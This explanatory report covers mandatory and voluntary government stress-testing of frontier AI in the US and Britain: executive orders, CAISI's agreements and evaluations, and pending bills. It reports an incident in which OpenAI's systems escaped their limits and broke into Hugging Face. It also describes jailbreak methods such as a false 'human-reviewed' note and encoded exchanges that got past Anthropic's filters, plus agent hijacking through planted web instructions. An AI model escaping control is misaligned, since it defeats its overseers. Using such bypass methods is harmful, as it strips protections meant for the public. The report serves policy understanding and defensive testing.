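# Mandatory government stress-testing of frontier AI: NIST, CISA and the case for and against compulsion

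## What is government stress-testing of AI, and what would make it mandatory?

In government stress-testing of AI, public agencies attack the most capable AI models to learn whether they could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether their protections hold. The United States and Britain each set up an institute for this work in November 2023. The British one, now called the AI Security Institute, has worked with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

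As of early December 2026, stress-testing of frontier AI models is voluntary at the federal level in the United States, because no federal statute requires developers to test their models or show them to a government tester. Several pending bills would change that, but *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 4 December 2026) reported that Congress had reached no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

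The models to be tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances, so a law has to define the term. One way is to set a threshold for the computing power used in training. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, covers any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), according to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, and it sorts developers into higher tiers by what they spend on AI. Another way is to measure what the model can do. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, uses a classified benchmark to measure hacking ability. Computing power is a convenient legal threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts, but it is a rough guide to danger because two models trained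 with the same computing power can differ a good deal in what they can do.

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. The term comes from military exercises in which a "red team" plays the enemy. "Adversarial testing" and "stress-testing" mean the same thing. Spring and Bawa's *AI Red Teaming* limits the term to evaluation by a third party, but developers also use it for the tests they run on their own models.

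Spring and Bawa, who wrote as officials of the US cyber-defence agency CISA, also argue that AI testing is less novel than many people think and belongs within ordinary software testing, which has been practised for more than four decades. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software flaws led to several deaths in 1986. The fault depended on the order in which operations happened to run, and such faults appear unpredictably and are hard to reproduce. A model that misbehaves on one attempt in fifty poses a similar problem, and the remedy in both cases is to run repeated trials. The comparison is weaker for general-purpose models than for a system such as automated brakes, which have a known job that testers can check. Nobody, including the developer, has a full list of what a general-purpose model can do, so much of the testing consists of discovering its capabilities.

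### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A capability test measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards reduced or removed. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models on laboratory troubleshooting and compares them with PhD-level experts. The models already outperformed the experts in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers results up to 2025.

A safeguard test checks whether someone can defeat the model's protections. These include training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests, and filters that screen what users type and what the model produces. The institute's red-teamers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past the protections. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, safeguards were improving, but every system the institute had tested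 could still be bypassed in some way.

An agency needs both measurements to judge a risk. Weak safeguards hardly matter for weapons risk if the model cannot help anyone make a weapon, but if it can, it matters a great deal whether a skilled attacker needs ten minutes or several weeks to get past them.

### Elicitation, and the need for early access

Suppose an invented company, Larkfield, has trained a model called Heron. A tester asks it 100 questions about growing a dangerous virus. Heron refuses 95 of them and answers five correctly. The tester can conclude very little from this score of 5 per cent, because a refusal and an inability to answer are scored the same way. Larkfield then supplies a version without the refusal training, and the score rises to 60 per cent. It rises to 75 per cent when the model also has a search tool and several attempts at each question.

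Testers get from 5 to 75 through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to draw out a model's full ability. Every capability score depends on it. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may show only that the testers did not try hard enough or did not have time.

Testers ask for models with reduced or removed safeguards so that they can evaluate national-security capabilities thoroughly, and NIST (2026) reports that developers frequently provide them to the US government's testers. Testing these models is also realistic, because some attackers will find a jailbreak, and where a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with modest resources can retrain it to stop refusing. But a model without safeguards exaggerates what an ordinary customer could get out of the finished product, so testers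 still have to attack the version that customers will use.

Testers want access before release because their findings are most useful then. The developer can still strengthen a filter, restrict who gets the model or postpone the launch. If testers learn that a model can find flaws in widely used software, the owners of that software can also start repairs before the public has the model. Early access matters even more for open-weight models, since a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The US testers have assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai published on 16 June 2026. They did not need permission, but the model was already available to the public when they tested it.

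Testers with early access may examine a different version of a model from the one the public gets, because developers keep adjusting it until launch. Attackers also keep inventing new methods afterwards. The American agreements therefore allow testing after release as well, according to ExecutiveGov.

### Who tests, who advises and who can compel

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, is the federal measurement and standards agency. Companies don't have to follow its guidance.

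The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that tests frontier models, under voluntary agreements with developers. It also leads the government's unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and helps write guidance. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced the change to CAISI in June 2025. Since October 2026 it has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a presidential order told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Much of the legislation and commentary still uses the name CAISI.

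The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, is the civilian cyber-defence agency. It offers security testing to public bodies and companies, publishes guidance and shares its knowledge of cyberattacks with CAISI. It can issue directives that bind civilian federal agencies, but not AI developers.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Defense's signals-intelligence agency, leads the classified benchmarking of models' hacking abilities under Executive Order 14409, but it cannot require developers to provide a model. The order asks developers to volunteer up to 30 days of access and expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* points out.

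Some of the Department of Energy's national laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons, so they have staff with the clearances to judge whether a model's answer reveals secrets. CAISI coordinates evaluations with the department. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs the Energy Secretary, among others, to work with industry on securing advanced AI, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this could include joint testing. The laboratories can advise and test, but they have no authority over an AI company's releases.

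Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier models and publishes what it learns about testing them. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the institute's mission as giving governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. The institute has no regulatory powers, so it too depends on developers' consent.

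The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the only body described here that can compel a developer to submit to a test. It enforces the European Union's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, carry out its own evaluations and require corrective measures, and a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Office also oversees guidance on how providers can meet their duties.

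### Three meanings of "mandatory"

People who call for mandatory testing may have quite different laws in mind. A law can require the developer to test its own model, require it to let the government test the model, or forbid release until some condition is met. To see how much these laws differ, suppose that a developer called Larkfield plans to release its model Heron on 1 March, and that Heron, without its safeguards, can give a novice real help with growing a dangerous virus.

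Under the current US system, Larkfield can invite CAISI to examine Heron, and most likely would if it already had an agreement. It can also decline, or offer a few days with the public version. The Congressional Research Service says possible gaps in the voluntary system include a major developer not taking part and a review too short to find the problem.

**A self-testing duty** is a legal duty on a developer to test its own model and record or report the results. Larkfield would have to test Heron, record its methods and findings, and publish them or file them with a regulator. Skipping the tests or lying about them would break the law, but releasing Heron on 1 March with the virus result in the file would not. Unless the law set out the methods, Larkfield would also decide how thoroughly to test, and a company that stopped at 5 per cent could truthfully report that figure. Some proposals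 add a private auditor. The auditor's effect would depend on who picks and pays them, and on whether they can insist on seeing the weakened version.

**An access duty** legally requires a developer to let a government tester examine the model. Larkfield would have to hand over Heron, and the government would no longer have to rely on the company's account of it. CAISI could do its own elicitation and might well find the virus problem even if Larkfield's staff had missed it. Much would depend on details such as how many weeks before release the access must begin and whether it includes a version without safeguards. If the law required only "access" and Larkfield supplied the public version, CAISI might be back at 5 per cent. Whatever CAISI found, officials could warn the company, or perhaps the public, and prepare hospitals and laboratories, but they could not use the access duty to stop Larkfield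 from releasing Heron on 1 March.

**A release condition** is a rule that a model may not be released until it has been reviewed or has met a standard. If the law required only a review, Larkfield would have to wait for CAISI to finish, perhaps into April, but could then release Heron with the problem unsolved. To meet a standard, Larkfield would have to strengthen the safeguards or remove the knowledge, and then satisfy the government that the fix worked. Only a required standard would let officials keep Heron off the market because of what a test had found.

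A standard that decides whether a product may go on sale is also the hardest to write, because somebody has to define a pass. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology raises a related problem with OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules, whose most important requirements, including evaluations for severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A company could still meet a self-testing duty by reporting whatever current methods find, but a standard for sale needs tests that can establish whether a product passes.

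Bills often combine these obligations. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced on 10 November 2026, would give the NSA access to a model before release and generally require the developer to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying it. The developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so the condition's effect would depend on the NSA's capacity to finish reviews on time.

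What counts as release also matters. Larkfield might use Heron internally for months before any customer sees it, to write software or help train the next model. A duty that starts with public release would not cover those months, when a thief could steal the model or the model could do damage on the company's network. The draft SAFE AI Act is meant to close this gap. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use as well as before outside release, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

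## What have American presidents ordered so far?

Presidents Biden and Trump have issued several orders on frontier AI since 2023, but only one order imposed a binding testing-related duty on developers. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report the results of their red-team tests to the government. It did not require them to give officials a model to test, or require models to meet a standard before release. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and his own orders on testing depend on companies' consent.

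### The 2023 duty to report test results

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, including the power to demand information from companies. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to do so. The term meant a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. A model with safeguards still counted if it had the underlying ability.

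Until Commerce wrote its own technical criteria, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on DNA, protein or other biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³ operations. These specialised models need far less computing power than a chatbot, so the general threshold would have missed them. Anyone with a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and computing power.

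Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, the results of red-team tests, and what they had done about any problems they found. Biden gave NIST 270 days, until late July 2024, to write guidelines for such tests, but the reports started in January 2024. Until the guidelines were ready, companies had to report any red-team tests they had already run on four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. They did not yet have to follow a common standard, as Boak reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (2024). Two companies could test the same ability in very different ways, which would have made it hard for officials to compare the results.

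Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, told Boak that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to meet that standard. The reporting duty set no safety standard, and officials could not use it to stop a release.

The order did not even impose a full duty on companies to test their own models. Under the interim arrangement, a company that had never tested its model on biological weapons had nothing to report on the subject. The permanent version referred to tests based on NIST's guidance, which arguably implied a duty to run them, but the text does not expressly require companies to do so.

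Biden also directed the Energy Department to develop tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats, but developers did not have to submit their models for testing with those tools.

### Commerce's proposed reporting rule

Commerce first collected the information through a mandatory survey issued on 26 January 2024. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a standing rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

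Suppose this rule had been in force and Larkfield, the invented developer, had planned to start training Heron in August. Larkfield would have had to notify the bureau by 15 April, because each quarterly notice covered plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, including some about red-team results. Larkfield would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions. After finishing its last large project, it would have had to confirm for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing new to report. Officials could not have run their own tests or delayed Heron's release at any point in this process.

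The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and computing clusters, and it acknowledged that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the order's threshold for models. It left the biological-sequence models to a separate survey. A company that failed to comply with the rule would have risked civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

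Critics questioned whether a president could use the Defense Production Act in this way. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that Biden had overreached, because earlier presidents had used the Act for shortages and production crises involving physical goods. The bureau answered that arms manufacturers were already building AI into aircraft, sensors and cyber-defence software, so the government needed to know which models were reliable and secure. It added that the Act expressly allows the government to gather information for studies of whether industry can support national defence. These arguments make a good case for a survey but a weaker one for permanent oversight of AI safety, since much of what the bureau wanted to know, such as whether a model could help a terrorist, is only loosely connected to military supply.

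The Act also lets the government inspect a company's premises and property. It is unclear whether that power could extend to testing a model, and neither Biden's order nor the proposed rule directed officials to try using it that way.

### The 2024 memorandum that divided the testing

On 24 October 2024, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, also known as NSM-25, divided the government's own testing among several agencies. The AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) became the main contact for developers and the lead for unclassified testing before release. Its tests were to cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models' ability to act on their own. The NSA was assigned classified tests of hacking ability. Testing for nuclear and radiological risks went to the Energy Department, which had to build the capacity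 to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. The department was to test the model largely as it came and, where appropriate, after further training that might reveal more of its ability.

The arrangements for biological and chemical weapons were less settled. The institute could run unclassified tests, but for classified ones the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute only had to draw up a roadmap within 210 days. The roadmap had to include safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for work on offensive weapons. A thorough test of whether a model can help build a weapon may look much like an attempt to build one.

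Biden set deadlines for the agencies, but developers had no duty to give them access to models. The institute had 180 days to test at least two frontier models, "subject to private sector cooperation". If an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding and any recommendations to the developer, which was free to ignore them.

The memorandum formally outlasted Executive Order 14110 by more than 16 months, until Trump rescinded it on 5 June 2026 and replaced it with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The public text of the new memorandum does not mention biological or chemical weapons and gives the Commerce Department no task, although Trump also ordered a classified annex. It provides for joint red-team exercises with willing companies, but their stated purpose is to protect American models,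 for instance from "distillation", in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The new memorandum also requires standard methods for testing AI in national-security work. CAISI's lead role in unclassified testing now rests on the Commerce Secretary's instructions and CAISI's own agreements with developers.

### Revocation and the AI Action Plan

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his second term. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, he called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. Commerce had estimated that its proposed rule would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, which is a light burden. A more serious burden was that companies would also have had to give the government sensitive information about unreleased models, though the Defense Production Act required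 officials to keep it confidential.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 still recommended testing. It called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, in partnership with the companies that develop them. It also recommended evaluating AI systems from rival countries. The plan was a statement of policy and created no duty for developers, so these partnerships required the companies' agreement.

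### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public, considering it too great a threat to cybersecurity. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026), from the newsletter binarybreakaway, traces Trump's next order to that announcement. CIO Dive likewise describes the order as a striking about-face forced by Mythos.

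Trump declined to sign an order that the White House had ready in May. It would have set a review period of up to 90 days, which technology executives and some of his advisers considered too long. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, allows up to 30 days. The signed order also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult. This gives NIST a say in the design, but the Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work.

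The disagreement over the number of days reflects conflicting interests. A developer loses revenue while a finished model waits for release, and a competitor may launch first. Testers need time to elicit the model's capabilities. Biden's memorandum gave the Energy Department 30 days for a first evaluation of nuclear and radiological risks alone, so a month is plausible for one kind of test but leaves little time for several in succession.

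*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs the agencies to design a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", which the NSA director decides with the help of a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". It can also work with the government to choose those partners, who receive the model early so that they can use it to make critical infrastructure more secure.

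The 30-day period therefore ends when the partners get the model, which may be before the public does. Suppose Larkfield plans to give Heron to a few banks and power companies on 1 February and to the public on 1 March. The government could get the model on 2 January, about two months before the public launch. But the order does not say how long before the public the partners must get the model, so Larkfield could instead give them Heron on 27 February. Larkfield could also comply by offering the government only three days, because 30 days is a maximum.

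Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading the section "to authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause does not mention a duty to give the government access, but the framework is voluntary, so it imposes no such duty either. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section of the order. Congress can still impose these requirements by law, and agencies keep whatever powers other statutes give them.

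Executive Order 14409 covers a narrower range of dangers than Biden's orders did, because a model qualifies as a covered frontier model only through its hacking ability. If Heron could help a novice grow a dangerous virus but was poor at hacking, it would not be covered, though Larkfield could still show it to CAISI under a separate agreement. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety to security. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear what resources will be available for tasks such as the benchmarking. It warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about several companies' models could attract hackers.

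Lawyers and journalists have questioned how voluntary the arrangement will be in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), says the order is voluntary in form but creates institutions, including the benchmark and a government-managed review before release. Lawmakers could later make that process compulsory without designing it from scratch. TechTarget, a technology publication, doubts that companies that sell to federal agencies or are bidding for contracts will feel free to refuse.

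The government has influence over its suppliers. NSPM-11 directs national-security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no supplier should be able to disable an AI system on which the armed forces depend. The policies don't mention refusing a pre-release review, but a company with large federal contracts might still think it unwise to refuse one. The administration has also intervened directly by requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service notes. These pressures may make companies cooperate, but they don't create a general duty to submit models for testing, and a developer without government contracts would feel the commercial pressure much less.

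### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. On 3 August the White House said it had finalised the framework, but did not publish it.

The order had left the framework to settle important questions, such as whether developers should supply a version without safeguards and what the government should do if it found a serious problem a week before launch. It did require protection for companies' confidential information and intellectual property, which could justify keeping some details of particular reviews secret. There seems to be less reason to keep the general rules secret, and outsiders who can't see them can't judge whether the government is getting enough access to find what it is looking for.

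### The White House Accord and what followed

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on frontier models. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities through internal controls and dedicated teams, work with independent outside auditors, and set up an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) on the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026).

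The accord resembles a self-testing duty with a private auditor, but without the force of law. None of the commitments the White House has announced gives a government tester access to a model, and the companies hire the auditors themselves. Still, the law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape expectations of reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That could matter in a negligence case, where a court decides what a careful company would have done.

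On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which led to CAISI's name change. It imposes no obligations on private companies, but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence". Only Congress could enact the definition. According to Arnold & Porter, enacting it could change which products existing AI laws cover.

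On 4 October Trump confirmed that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. It will consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton said the force had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government, according to Cybernews's *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. The force could use it to recommend compulsory testing, but its charter instead calls for ways to strengthen the government's response to incidents under existing powers.

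Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories of the accord on 3 December, and the White House then announced the first deadlines. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

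The companies also promised that by the end of December they would announce a timetable for technical controls on their models. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) quotes the statement as listing "cybersecurity and biosecurity" among the areas the controls must cover. But the controls' stated purpose is to keep models from getting into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. They respond to incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI's systems escaped their limits and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company could install such controls without ever testing whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon.

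## How does NIST's AI centre test a model, and with what means?

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements, and the company decides what to change after hearing the results. It has about $15 million to spend in 2026 and probably a few dozen staff. It has had no permanent director since July.

### The agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with CAISI in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST announced that each company's memorandum of understanding gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce risks. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

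On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with three more developers: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The stated purposes of such agreements had shifted since 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* now lists helping government clearly understand "the state of international AI competition", which is separate from assessing whether a model is safe to release. The announcement does not mention a minimum period of access or any obligation on a company to fix what the testers find.

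NIST also said in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The announcement does not name the models or give the length of each evaluation, so the total could count an afternoon with a question set the same as a month of attacks by specialists.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, has signed an agreement and tells CAISI in January that its model Heron is nearly ready. Larkfield and CAISI must first agree on the form of access. Larkfield could let CAISI's staff use Heron over the internet, much as a customer would, along with a second version without the refusal training. That would be enough for most tests of hacking or laboratory knowledge.

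An official who wants to know whether Heron can solve a secret problem in nuclear weapon design cannot type the problem into a company's ordinary servers. Larkfield would have to make the model available on computers cleared for classified work, and the 2026 agreements support testing in such settings. Larkfield would then have to trust the security of those computers as well as its own, because a thief who copied Heron's weights would have the whole model.

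To judge the answers, CAISI can draw on the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of specialists from across the government that it chairs. The founding members in November 2024 were the Department of Defense, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The taskforce's subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

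The members jointly develop tests, assess risks and run red-team exercises. In Heron's case, a chemist from a national laboratory might check whether a plausible-looking synthesis would work, and an NSA analyst might judge whether a competent hacker could already carry out a particular network attack. A small centre could hardly employ specialists in all these subjects. But the members also have jobs in their own agencies, so CAISI depends on those agencies to spare them when a model arrives.

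Testing usually starts with sets of questions that a computer can give to many models in the same way. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions CAISI developed with Scale AI, a company that sells data and evaluations to AI developers. PhD-level evaluators reviewed the questions, which cover procedures that could be used for good or harm. When Scale tested about 30 frontier models, they typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67 per cent correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

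Scale also found that models usually answered questions even when they had recognised them as potentially dangerous. Its researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they found no such relationship. While this finding is useful for understanding safeguards, the accuracy scores are harder to interpret because they measure how often the model was right, not how much a person would gain from it. That gain, called uplift, is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Measuring it requires comparing people who have the model with people who do not.

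DualChem kept its questions out of public circulation so that models could not learn the answers in training. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, gave this as a reason for governments to have their own tests. The secrecy also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the questions are any good.

Question sets are less useful for testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks using tools such as a web browser. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way, such as sending the traveller's passport details to the wrong site. To catch such mistakes, testers have to examine every step the agent took, which makes each test slower. Kapoor said there was still no standard way to do this.

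Meanwhile, other testers attack Heron's safeguards. If an attack works, CAISI reports it to Larkfield, whose engineers change a filter or retrain the model. The testers then try again, because a slightly altered version of the attack often still works after the fix.

### The weakness in ChatGPT Agent

In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws that July in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software for its user. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used the flaws to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

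CAISI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless because other protections blocked their use. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report.

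This is probably the best public evidence that CAISI's work makes products safer. Conventional security testers might have dismissed the software flaws, and someone testing only the model's behaviour might never have found them. Voluntary cooperation was easy in this case because the repair was quick and OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to make it. A finding that called for a three-month delay would strain the arrangement far more.

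### Attacks on Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic gave the American and British institutes repeated access to its "constitutional classifiers", AI filters meant mainly to block help with biological and other weapons. The testers received versions of the models with different levels of protection, including some with none, so they could tell whether an attack had beaten the filter or the model lacked the information to answer.

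They found that a user could get past an early version of the filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the request. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the filters did not recognise them. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it patched the first weakness but redesigned the safeguards in response to the second, because a patch would have stopped only that one attack.

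Anthropic credited the two governments' teams together, so its account does not show how much of this was CAISI's work. The testers worked with successive prototypes over many months. That length of access matters because a single visit shortly before launch would have been too late for a redesign.

### The joint tests of 2024

The American and British institutes published their first joint tests of new models in late 2024, covering an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December. They compared each with models already available. Both models are long obsolete, but the reports remain among the most detailed public accounts of how the American institute tested a model before release.

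One of its tests used 40 public hacking challenges, in which the model had to find and exploit a flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. Claude solved 13 (32.5 per cent) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35 per cent), a difference that means very little. OpenAI's o1 later solved 18 (45 per cent), including three in cryptography that none of the comparison models had solved. That is better evidence of a new ability, though the sample is still small.

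The institute also tried publicly known jailbreaks on Claude's built-in safeguards, and most worked. The joint reports described their results as preliminary because the testers had limited time and resources. Neither institute told the public whether the models were safe enough to release, and neither had a standard for deciding.

### Evaluations of Chinese models

If anyone can download a model's weights, CAISI can test the model and publish the results without the developer's agreement. On 30 September 2025 it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4.

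The evaluation covered ability, cost, security and political bias. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software-engineering and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One of the American models cost on average 35 per cent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

In CAISI's hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI called DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and gave away users' login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

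The hijacking result matters to any business choosing a model to run its agents. The jailbreak result is less useful for judging the risk from a determined criminal, who could retrain any open-weight model, Chinese or American, to stop refusing. That risk depends more on the models' underlying abilities, where DeepSeek was behind.

CAISI has since assessed other Chinese models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. This work serves American commercial and diplomatic interests as well as security. The published scores are still useful, but CAISI has published no equally detailed reports on the newest American models, which are generally more capable and so potentially more dangerous.

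### Guidance for developers

In response to Biden's 2023 order, the institute published a first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) in 2024 to guide developers in testing their own models. The draft advises developers to work out how people might misuse a planned model, decide how much risk to accept, and protect the weights from theft. They should then measure the risk, release the model only once that risk is under control, watch for misuse afterwards, and tell the public what they have done.

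Each developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk, so two companies could both follow the advice and reach opposite decisions about the same model. NIST published a second draft of the advice in January 2025 and took comments until March, but had not finalised it when the institute became CAISI that June.

NIST's more recent guidance on uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is a call for comments on a first public draft, issued on 24 November and open until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence.) Congress could require developers to test for uplift before NIST has finished, but the law would then have to set out a method or leave each company to choose one.

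### Money, staff and legal standing

CAISI's $15 million for 2026 consists of $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances agencies' computer systems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times as many. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, counts only the $10 million from Congress and puts the British budget at about eight times that. Together, the two ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

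CAISI may have roughly 30 or 40 people. This is a rough guess, based on Transformer's ratio and AI Directory's report that UK AISI says it has over 100 technical staff, and the ratio may cover all employees. Transformer says people in the field widely regard CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led research at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

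The difference in means may already show in the results. OpenAI's published account of its tests on GPT-5.6 lists several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI, according to Transformer, and the same is true of Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable. CAISI may have concentrated on classified questions or asked the companies not to publish its findings, so these accounts don't show that it found nothing. People outside the government can't tell which explanation is right.

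The Commerce Secretary sets CAISI's role by instruction and can change it, as happened in 2025. Other officials do not have to act on CAISI's advice, and Transformer reports that its evaluations had little influence on the administration's decision to restrict Mythos and Fable. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June 2026, would write CAISI's present role into law and authorise $20 million, which Congress would still have to appropriate.

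### A year of upheaval

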